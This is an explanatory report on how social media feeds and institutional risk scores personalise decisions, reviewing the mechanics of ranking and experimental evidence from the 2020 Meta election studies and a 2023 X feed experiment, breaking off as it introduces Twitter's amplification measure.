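# Algorithmic personalisation: its effects on what people see and how institutions decide

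## How feeds rank posts and how institutions score people

Algorithmic personalisation is the use of software to predict how individual people will behave, and to adjust what they see, or how an organisation treats them, to fit the prediction. Its most familiar form is the social media feed. Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and X each run a recommender system, which predicts how a person will respond to each of many items and uses the predictions to choose and order what that person sees. The result is called an algorithmic feed. The older chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Facebook still offers one under a tab labelled "Following".

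Schools, employers and public bodies use similar predictions to decide whom to help, interview or investigate. They use records of past cases to estimate how likely a pupil is to drop out, an applicant to do well in a job, or a benefit claim to contain an error. Much of the statistics is the same as in feed ranking, but the consequences for the person are different.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

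A feed starts from far more posts than anyone could read. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook first collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out those that moderation has flagged. A small, fast model then cuts this pool to about 500 posts. Suggested posts from strangers come from a much bigger pool. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds.

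For each remaining post, further models then estimate the probability of each kind of response from the user. They draw on the user's profile, meaning the data and inferences the system holds about that person, and on facts about the post and its author. One input Meta lists is how many times in the past week the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts. For short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists the chance that the user will watch to the end, like the video, hide it or ask to see less of its kind. According to a longer Meta guide to its ranking, the main Facebook feed has more than 100 prediction models.

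Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe this stage from the inside in unusual detail in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. Their model takes up to 1,000 posts shown in a member's feed over the past year, each followed by a record of whether the member lingered, liked, commented, shared, or did none of these. It learns from millions of these histories to predict the action that follows each post. To build a feed, the software adds about 500 new candidate posts to the end of a member's history and predicts how the member would respond to each.

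A list needs a single order, so the software has to turn these probabilities into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that response. Take two posts and two responses:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
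|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first. If a reply counts as ten likes, post B ranks first, with a score of (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54. B overtakes A once a reply counts as more than 1.5 likes. The posts, the user and the predictions stay the same throughout, so changing the weights alone changes what people see. Weights can also be negative. If post B has a 4% chance of being hidden by the user, post A has none, and a hide counts as −10, then B's score drops from 0.54 to 0.14 and A ranks first again.

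The core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum, often with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The paper also reports that platforms struggle to work out which weights would best keep people coming back. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and observational data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. Platforms therefore rely a good deal on judgement, which they sometimes revise. Facebook, for example, changed its weights in 2018 to favour active responses such as comments. Outsiders can sometimes inspect the ranking code. X released code for its "For you" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported.

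After scoring posts, platforms filter them and apply final rules to the feed. Facebook's software avoids putting several videos in a row, then adds recommended posts, then advertisements. Some interventions are manual. In an essay on feed design, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, cites leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which the company pushes chosen videos into feeds until they reach a set number of views.

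The last step is learning from what the user does next. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day with new interactions. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so it measures how long the user was willing to watch each one. This creates a feedback loop in which the system's output changes behaviour or records, which then become its input. A post near the top gets more clicks partly because of its position, and those clicks then count as evidence that it belongs there.

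D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small version of such a feedback loop. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one, and could then "highlight" it, which stood in for a like or a share. In their model, a click adds one point to an article's popularity and a highlight adds a bonus of up to 100 points, so one highlighted click can count as much as 101 plain ones. A separate setting controls personalisation. At its maximum, the rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each ignore clicks from the other two groups.

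People with more extreme views highlighted articles more often, which moved the articles they preferred up the list. More moderate readers tend to click near the top, so they read those articles too. In an experiment with human participants, a ranking that combined strong personalisation with a strong bonus led to more extreme and more polarised reading than a neutral ranking did. The experiment changed both settings at once, so only the simulations can separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on but did not measure whether their opinions changed.

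### Engagement and what people want

Most of the responses in these formulas are engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms rely on engagement because every session produces more of it at no cost, and because it works commercially. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users they had kept on largely chronological feeds for months or years spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to return.

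It is harder to say whether ranking by engagement works for the user. Researchers borrow a distinction from economics between revealed preferences, which are what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Ranking by engagement treats revealed preferences as a guide to stated ones. But a click has many possible causes. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

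In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm picked tweets that users wanted to see. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts those users followed, and asked the users whether they wanted to see others like each tweet. Users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones to the algorithm's picks.

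*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the ranking for this gap. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable material than an engagement-maximising feed contained. The researchers recruited only people who showed the gap, so the study does not measure how common it is.

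*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a theoretical paper, models people who often choose in the moment what they would not choose on reflection. It assumes a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. In the model, users can still end up with long sessions that they get very little from, and a series of changes can steadily raise engagement until people abruptly quit. For some kinds of change in content, more engagement does leave users happier, but the platform cannot tell from engagement figures alone which kind of change it is making.

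Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality material such as clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Even a company that cared only about activity would have chosen the wrong feed if it had relied on a one-month test.

One remedy is to ask people. Meta shows a random sample of Facebook users a one-question survey on how well the video they have just watched matches their interests, then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the survey-based model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high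 survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, so the two goals need not conflict. But few people see a survey, and a platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Meta adds its survey prediction to the sum alongside the engagement predictions.

### Language models inside the ranking

Older recommender systems relied mainly on data about who had clicked on a post and how many people had liked it, so they had little information about new posts or new users. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to fill this gap by processing the text of posts.

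Ramanujam and colleagues, engineers at LinkedIn, feed a language model two kinds of text. One gives a member's headline, job history, skills and location, and the posts the member has responded to. The other is a candidate post with details of its author. The model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the member's. Training moves the numbers for a member and a post closer together if the member responded to the post, and further apart if not. LinkedIn has since replaced five separate systems for finding candidate posts with one based on a language model, according to VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model*. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that in November 2026 the company also described a model that compares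 posts with a summary of each member's profile, on factors including job title, seniority and education.

The language model plays a smaller part in the ranking stage. Hertel and colleagues use one to condense each member's profile into numbers, refreshed daily, which helps most with members who have fewer than ten recorded actions. They also tried having a language model rank posts by giving it the post and the member's history as text, asking whether the member would click, and using the probability of "Yes" as the prediction. This version never beat the existing ranker in live use. It handled counts such as likes poorly, could not easily represent how close two members were, and needed hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per post, while the eventual system needs two. The eventual system raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, with no significant change for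 new members.

None of this alters the objective, the quantity that a system aims to maximise or predict. LinkedIn's engineers trained the language model that finds candidate posts on engagement logs, to increase the number of members who respond to something each day. Representing a post's subject more accurately improves predictions of who will respond, but doesn't make a response a better sign of what the member wants. Language models do give users another way to state their preferences. Since October 2026 Facebook users have been able to describe their interests in their own words, and a language model interprets the request. Meta combines such requests with its existing signals, Trattner notes, so later behaviour may still outweigh them.

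### How an institution turns records into a decision

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, and an institution uses it to decide how to treat them. To produce one, the institution starts with past cases whose outcomes it knows. A school district, for example, has records of former pupils' attendance, marks, changes of school, and whether they graduated. Analysts fit a model to these records to find which combinations of entries went with dropping out, then apply it to current pupils. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 pupils with a score of 0.3 will drop out, but the school cannot tell from the score which ones.

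A score affects people only once the institution attaches a decision to it, for example by setting a cut-off and treating everyone above it the same way. In an invented example, a city pays a benefit to 10,000 households and has overpaid 200 of them. A strict cut-off flags 500 households, including 120 of the overpaid ones. The other 380, or 76% of those flagged, are investigated needlessly, and 80 overpayments are missed. A looser cut-off flags 1,500 households and catches 170 overpayments, but needless investigations rise to 1,330. Moving the cut-off changes who bears the errors, just as changing the weights on a feed changes what people see. In general, when the thing predicted is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the model is much better than chance.

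The other way is to rank by score. If the city has staff for only 300 visits, it can visit the 300 households with the top scores. Whether a household gets a visit then depends on the other households' scores as well as its own. Similarly, if an employer interviews only the top 30 job applicants, the applicant ranked 31st doesn't get an interview, however good their score.

Like feeds that predict engagement, institutions predict what they have recorded instead of what they care about. Benefit investigators find errors only in the files they open. In the data, "a good employee" may mean one whom a past manager rated highly. This creates feedback loops. If no one investigates a household, no overpayment is recorded, so the model keeps treating similar households as safe. A rejected applicant gets no chance to prove the score wrong. Help can also distort the records. If a pupil flagged as at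 risk graduates because a teacher stepped in, the prediction later looks like a false alarm. Correction is also slow, because a school that scores 12-year-olds must wait years to learn who graduated, whereas LinkedIn can compare yesterday's predictions with yesterday's clicks.

The most basic difference from a feed is that institutions score people rather than posts. A bad prediction on a feed wastes a few seconds of the user's time, though the people who write the posts have more at stake because they compete for scarce attention. Institutions' decisions often allocate something scarce, such as interviews or places on a support programme, or impose something binding, such as a demand for repayment. Many institutions leave the final decision to an official, but this protects people only to the extent that the official is willing to overrule the score. Automation bias, the tendency to follow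 a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes officials less likely to do so.

An institution's scoring is also much harder to avoid than a feed. A Facebook user can hide posts, switch to the chronological tab or close the app. In the European Union, as Trattner explains, the Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. A benefit claimant cannot switch to another benefits office, and may not know that a score exists. A platform that annoys its users eventually loses some of them, which is a crude sign of a problem. An agency that wrongly investigates the same families year after year gets no such signal, and depends on complaints, courts, journalists or its own audits to discover its errors.

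### How researchers measure the effects

The strongest evidence about cause comes from randomised experiments, which assign people to different versions of a system by chance, so that any later difference between large groups is probably due to the version. Platforms run these experiments constantly and call them A/B tests. If an experiment changes only some people's feeds, it misses what would happen if everyone's changed, such as authors learning to write for the new ranking. Researchers can also audit a system by running automated accounts and recording what it shows them. These audits isolate the system's behaviour well but don't show how people react, and a scripted account may not behave much like a person. Observational studies compare people or records without intervening. They can cover real decisions on a large scale, including those that no institution would randomise, but people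 who watch extreme videos, for example, may differ from other viewers in ways that have nothing to do with recommendations.

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people already differ on an outcome, so that they can compare results across different scales. If test scores average 500 with an SD of 100, an effect of 0.1 SD is ten points. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile, while 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users rated the algorithm's picks 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones overall, but 0.18 SD lower among political tweets. Both effects are small for any one reader. Effects on lasting attitudes tend to be smaller still. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking seldom shift well-being or polarisation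 enough for a typical experiment to detect. A null result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study had too few people to detect a small one. The best guide to which is the range of effects consistent with the data.

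## Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

### The 2018 change of weights

During 2017 Facebook's users commented on, liked and reshared posts less and less, and the company's data scientists never worked out why. In early 2018 Facebook responded by adding a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to its feed ranking. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, sets out the formula from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and an RSVP to an event earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and about five different words were enough to make a comment significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word comment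 was therefore worth 9 points.

Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). The 2018 formula gave comments and longer reshares far more weight than either. Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and used experiments with extra likes and comments to predict how much more people would post. The two aims sometimes conflicted. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare still earned 5 or 30 points.

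Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being even if they spent less time on the site. Drawing on the same leak, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other publishers.

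One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents worked best. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. There was also no comparison group of parties under the old ranking. Still, the complaints came from several countries and were consistent with the incentives in the ranking formula. If the parties are right, the ranking affected politics by changing what they wrote, which could have influenced even people who never opened Facebook.

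Facebook's data scientists focused on a part of the formula that boosted posts likely to be reshared in long chains, and in spring 2020 the company reduced this boost for political and health content. Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it reduced engagement. Facebook also cut the "angry" emoji to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for about 1 October 2020, to zero. The feed that academics tested that autumn therefore differed somewhat from the one described in the leaked memos.

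### Three altered feeds

The tests were part of a joint project between Meta's researchers and a group of academics. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not block a result. The academics took no money from the company and filed their analysis plans before they had the data. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

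All three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with the election on 3 November. Participants had accepted an invitation at the top of their feed and filled in surveys before and after the vote. Each experiment changed one aspect of the feed for a random group, while a control group kept the standard algorithmic feed.

In the first experiment, Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half.

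In the second study, Guess and colleagues took another sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of them. These users saw much less political news, from both untrustworthy and reliable sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They used the site only slightly less, spending 64% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more for the control group.

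*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which tested the effects of echo chambers on 23,377 users. A Facebook model scored each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and the researchers scored Pages and groups by their followers or members. They then demoted all posts from sources on the participant's own side, including holiday photos, because even non-political posts can signal which side someone is on. They demoted these posts as much as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

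The table shows the average share of each Facebook feed that came from a user's own political side and from the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear political leaning.

| Feed | From like-minded sources | From the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithmic feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological feed | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

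In the last row, an average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. Posts from sources that leaned neither way filled most of the freed space, since few people follow many accounts from the other side. Participants also responded to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than the control group did, which partly offset the change.

### Attitudes hardly moved

None of the three altered feeds significantly changed polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. People with the chronological feed were no more or less likely to vote, and people without reshares were no more or less likely to trust the media, believe the election was legitimate or support political violence.

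Knowledge is a partial exception, because participants without reshares knew less about the news, although this may not hold for Facebook users in general (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Guess's explanation is that more reshared posts come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares removes more good information than bad.

Nyhan and colleagues, who give the most precise figures, measured eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD in the direction of more consistent partisanship, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would predict. The data rule out an effect larger than 0.12 SD on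 any of the eight. The researchers also found no significant effect in any of 272 combinations of outcome and subgroup, with subgroups such as people with little political knowledge or very one-sided feeds.

Three months of a substantially different feed did not detectably change what people thought. Part of the reason may be that Facebook showed people little politics to begin with. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median US user saw there, and news made up 6.7%. Most people also hear about politics from television, friends and family, and persuading people is hard late in a bitter presidential campaign.

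### Sorting people by the news they see

A fourth study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón and colleagues, 2023), used aggregated data on 208 million US users from September 2020 to the start of February 2021. The researchers compared the political news that people could have seen from their friends, Pages and groups with what the feed showed them and what they then clicked, liked or shared. For each stage they calculated a segregation index, which is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same outlets in the same proportions and 1 if they see no outlets in common.

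The index for news that people saw was about 0.35 when counted by website, and it rose at each stage, from the news available to people, to the news they were shown, to the news they engaged with. That looks like a filter bubble, in which the algorithm adds to the sorting that people do for themselves. The study also found that a large part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent of the same size. Most of the misinformation was in that conservative part of the news.

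The claim about the algorithm is weaker than the claim about the audience. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, solomonmg (2023), a former Facebook researcher who had studied the same question with data from 2014, pointed out that the rise in segregation between the content available to users and the content shown to them disappears if one counts individual stories instead of websites. YouTube, for example, hosts videos for the far left and the far right, so as a single website it appears to have a mixed audience, even if hardly anyone watches both kinds. If the ranking shows fewer YouTube links for an unrelated reason, such as slow loading, the website-level index rises although no story has a more one-sided audience than before.

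González-Bailón and colleagues warn that counting by website understates segregation. Counted by individual story, segregation is much higher even before the feed is ranked, and on average the ranking does not add to it. Ranking slightly increases segregation for stories shared by friends and Pages and reduces it for stories shared in groups. The chronological feed experiment also suggests that ranking does not increase segregation, since the algorithm showed people less political content from their own side than the chronological feed did. These findings do not rule out an effect from Facebook's other recommender systems, which suggest friends and groups and so influence which stories are available to rank.

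### What a three-month experiment can miss

Magdalena Wojcieszak, who co-authored the studies, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that changes to platforms' algorithms do not influence users' political opinions and attitudes. Her claim goes beyond what the experiments can establish.

The experiment could have missed a small effect that builds up over time. Suppose that the standard feed adds 0.01 SD to affective polarisation every three months. Nyhan and colleagues would probably miss this, because they estimated that the smallest such effect their sample could detect was 0.019 SD. If nothing faded, the increases would add up to 0.4 SD over ten years, enough to move someone from the middle to about the 66th percentile. If each increase wore off within months, the total would stay close to zero. Earlier research on persuasion suggests that effects fade, but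 it mostly concerns single messages, not a feed that people open every day. solomonmg, who is sceptical of the filter bubble, also thinks the data are too noisy to rule out small effects that compound.

A related problem is that participants had used Facebook for years before the experiment altered their feeds. If the algorithm had already shaped whom they followed and what they believed, removing it for three months might undo very little. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers who ran a later experiment on X suspected this. Nyhan and colleagues have some evidence against it, because people who had joined Facebook recently responded no differently from long-standing users. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and they concede that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

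Everyone else's feed also stayed the same. Someone with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. More importantly, the Polish party in the leaked report would have had no reason to change its posts when only a few thousand Americans had a new feed. The 2018 documents concern how the supply of posts changes when the ranking changes for everybody, whereas the 2020 experiments kept that supply almost constant. The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, although the experiments are much better designed and address a narrower question.

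Finally, the participants were volunteers. About 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and they were heavier users than average. Weighting the answers to match the wider population corrects for differences the researchers could measure, but not for unmeasured traits that made people more likely to agree.

### The emergency measures

The sharpest dispute is about the control group. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the algorithmic feed used as the control for the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset of links to more than a thousand news sources, they found that untrustworthy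 sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until March 2021.

Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut such content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap under ordinary ranking would have been about 22%, roughly half as large. This correction is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the drop began 40 days into the experiment. A surge of false claims after the vote may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

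Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might differ if the chronological feed were compared with another ranking system. That does not fully answer the objection that the comparison changed halfway through without readers knowing. The consequences for the findings on attitudes are harder to work out. A chronological feed might have done more good compared with Facebook's usual ranking than with an unusually clean version of it. The other two experiments are less affected because both groups in each kept the algorithmic feed and so presumably got the emergency measures. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Meta has not published the dates and effects of most of the 63 changes.

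### Two papers from 2026

The project's newer experiments have also found no effects on attitudes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the vote. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of the candidates or even donations. Most presidential adverts went to each party's own supporters and many asked for money, so removing them may have taken away little persuasion.

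Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, examine whether averages hide a badly affected minority. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, but 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources on that platform, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For the most exposed 2.5%, these sources provided about 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups. The researchers removed the sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform changed measurably. The researchers also found no measurable change among the heaviest consumers, though those estimates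 were less precise.

For most participants this was a small change, about three posts out of 250 a day on Facebook. The definition of an untrustworthy source was also narrow, since Meta's fact-checkers had to flag a source twice before it counted. For COVID vaccines, UTS notes, unflagged misleading posts had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers flagged. The experiment can no longer be repeated in the United States because Meta ended its third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

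## The "For you" feed on X

The Meta experiments took an algorithmic feed away from people who already had one. In summer 2023, academics at European universities ran an experiment on X (called Twitter until that July) that also gave the algorithmic feed to people who weren't using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back.

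X has two tabs. "Following" is a chronological feed. "For you", the default, is an algorithmic feed that reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from other accounts. Any user can choose a tab, so the researchers could run their experiment without the company's help. They recruited US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which tab they used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that tab for about seven weeks and answering a second survey, which 4,965 people completed. Their average age was 50, and 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.

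Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed. Among these 3,759 people, the researchers compared those who stayed on it with those who switched it off. Among the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed, they compared those who stayed on it with those who switched the algorithm on.

### Opinions moved in one direction only

The first three columns of figures below cover people who began on the chronological feed. The last column gives the change among people who switched the algorithm off, compared with those who kept it. Differences are in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects consistent with the data) in brackets.

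| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Difference | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

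The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president. None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (range 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction, and the reported statistics imply a range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. A full reversal would have moved it 0.12 SD the other way, which is outside that range, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

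Party allegiance and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other side) did not change in either comparison. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimated effect on the two combined was within 0.01 SD of zero, although their views on particular issues did shift. Most of that shift came from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample is too small to test that difference reliably.

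### Why switching off may not undo the effect

A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each tab, and a language model classified them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts by less, from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, as one might expect in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

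The researchers think that the effect lasts because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. For example, someone on the chronological feed might switch to "For you", see a post by an activist they had never heard of, and follow the activist. If they later go back to "Following", they will still see the activist's posts because they still follow the account.

Data on 2,387 participants who shared their account names fit this explanation. Those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but did not follow a greater number of liberal accounts or news outlets. In their "Following" tabs, which the algorithm does not directly influence, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (range 2.6 to 15.5) than in the same tab of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such gap before the experiment.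 People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

This could explain why a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes in the Meta experiments, where participants kept their existing connections. On X, the same researchers tested both directions with the same questions in the same weeks, and detected an effect only from switching the algorithmic feed on. A null result from switching a feed off is therefore weak evidence that the feed never influenced anyone.

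The X results do not show that Facebook's feed had a hidden effect. About half the posts in the X sample were political, whereas politics was only a small fraction of what the median US user saw on Facebook in 2020. The two studies defined political content differently, but the gap is so large that Facebook's ranking may have had less political influence to undo. To test this, researchers would have to give Facebook's algorithmic feed to people who had not been using one, which the Meta experiments did not do.

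The explanation is also unproven on X itself, because the researchers randomised the tab and not the accounts that people followed. Opinions may last once people have formed them, whoever they follow afterwards, or the two groups may have differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Since "For you" is the default, many people on the chronological feed had probably tried it before, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm more than that of first encountering it.

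Nature Asia's press summary, *Social sciences* (2026), goes further than the data when it reports that the effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred persistence from people who had used the algorithm before the study began and whose views did not change when they switched to the chronological feed. Nobody turned the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment.

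### How much weight the result can bear

The comparison that found an effect included about 1,200 people, and the findings on whom they followed are based on 556. The first two ranges in the table each run from less than one percentage point to around ten times as much. An effect at the bottom would matter little, while one at the top would be large for seven weeks of ordinary browsing. The combined index is more reliable than any single row because it uses one test instead of several.

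Other weaknesses look less serious. About 22% of participants dropped out between the surveys, but the rates were almost identical for the two assigned feeds. Most of the data on whether people kept to their assigned feed are self-reported. About 85% said they did so always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those whose feed the extension could check.

Costa asks in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from the university where Gauthier works, what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. In the study, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along: 42.5% against 43.3% on Republican priorities, 25.2% against 23.4% on the Trump investigations and 40.9% against 41.0% on Zelensky. If the feed kept shifting opinion at the same rate, the long-standing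 users' views should have shifted much further. This suggests that the effect levels off fairly quickly, though people were not randomly assigned to these two groups, which may have differed for other reasons.

All the participants were active users in one country, during a summer when Trump's legal troubles were constantly in the news. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative at that time and place, and that the same kind of ranking could favour the left elsewhere (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026).

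### What the ranking promoted between 2020 and 2024

The tilt towards conservative posts is older than Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to measure how far the algorithm spread posts by 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Most of the team worked for Twitter. Their measure was:

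amplification = (share of algorithmic-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

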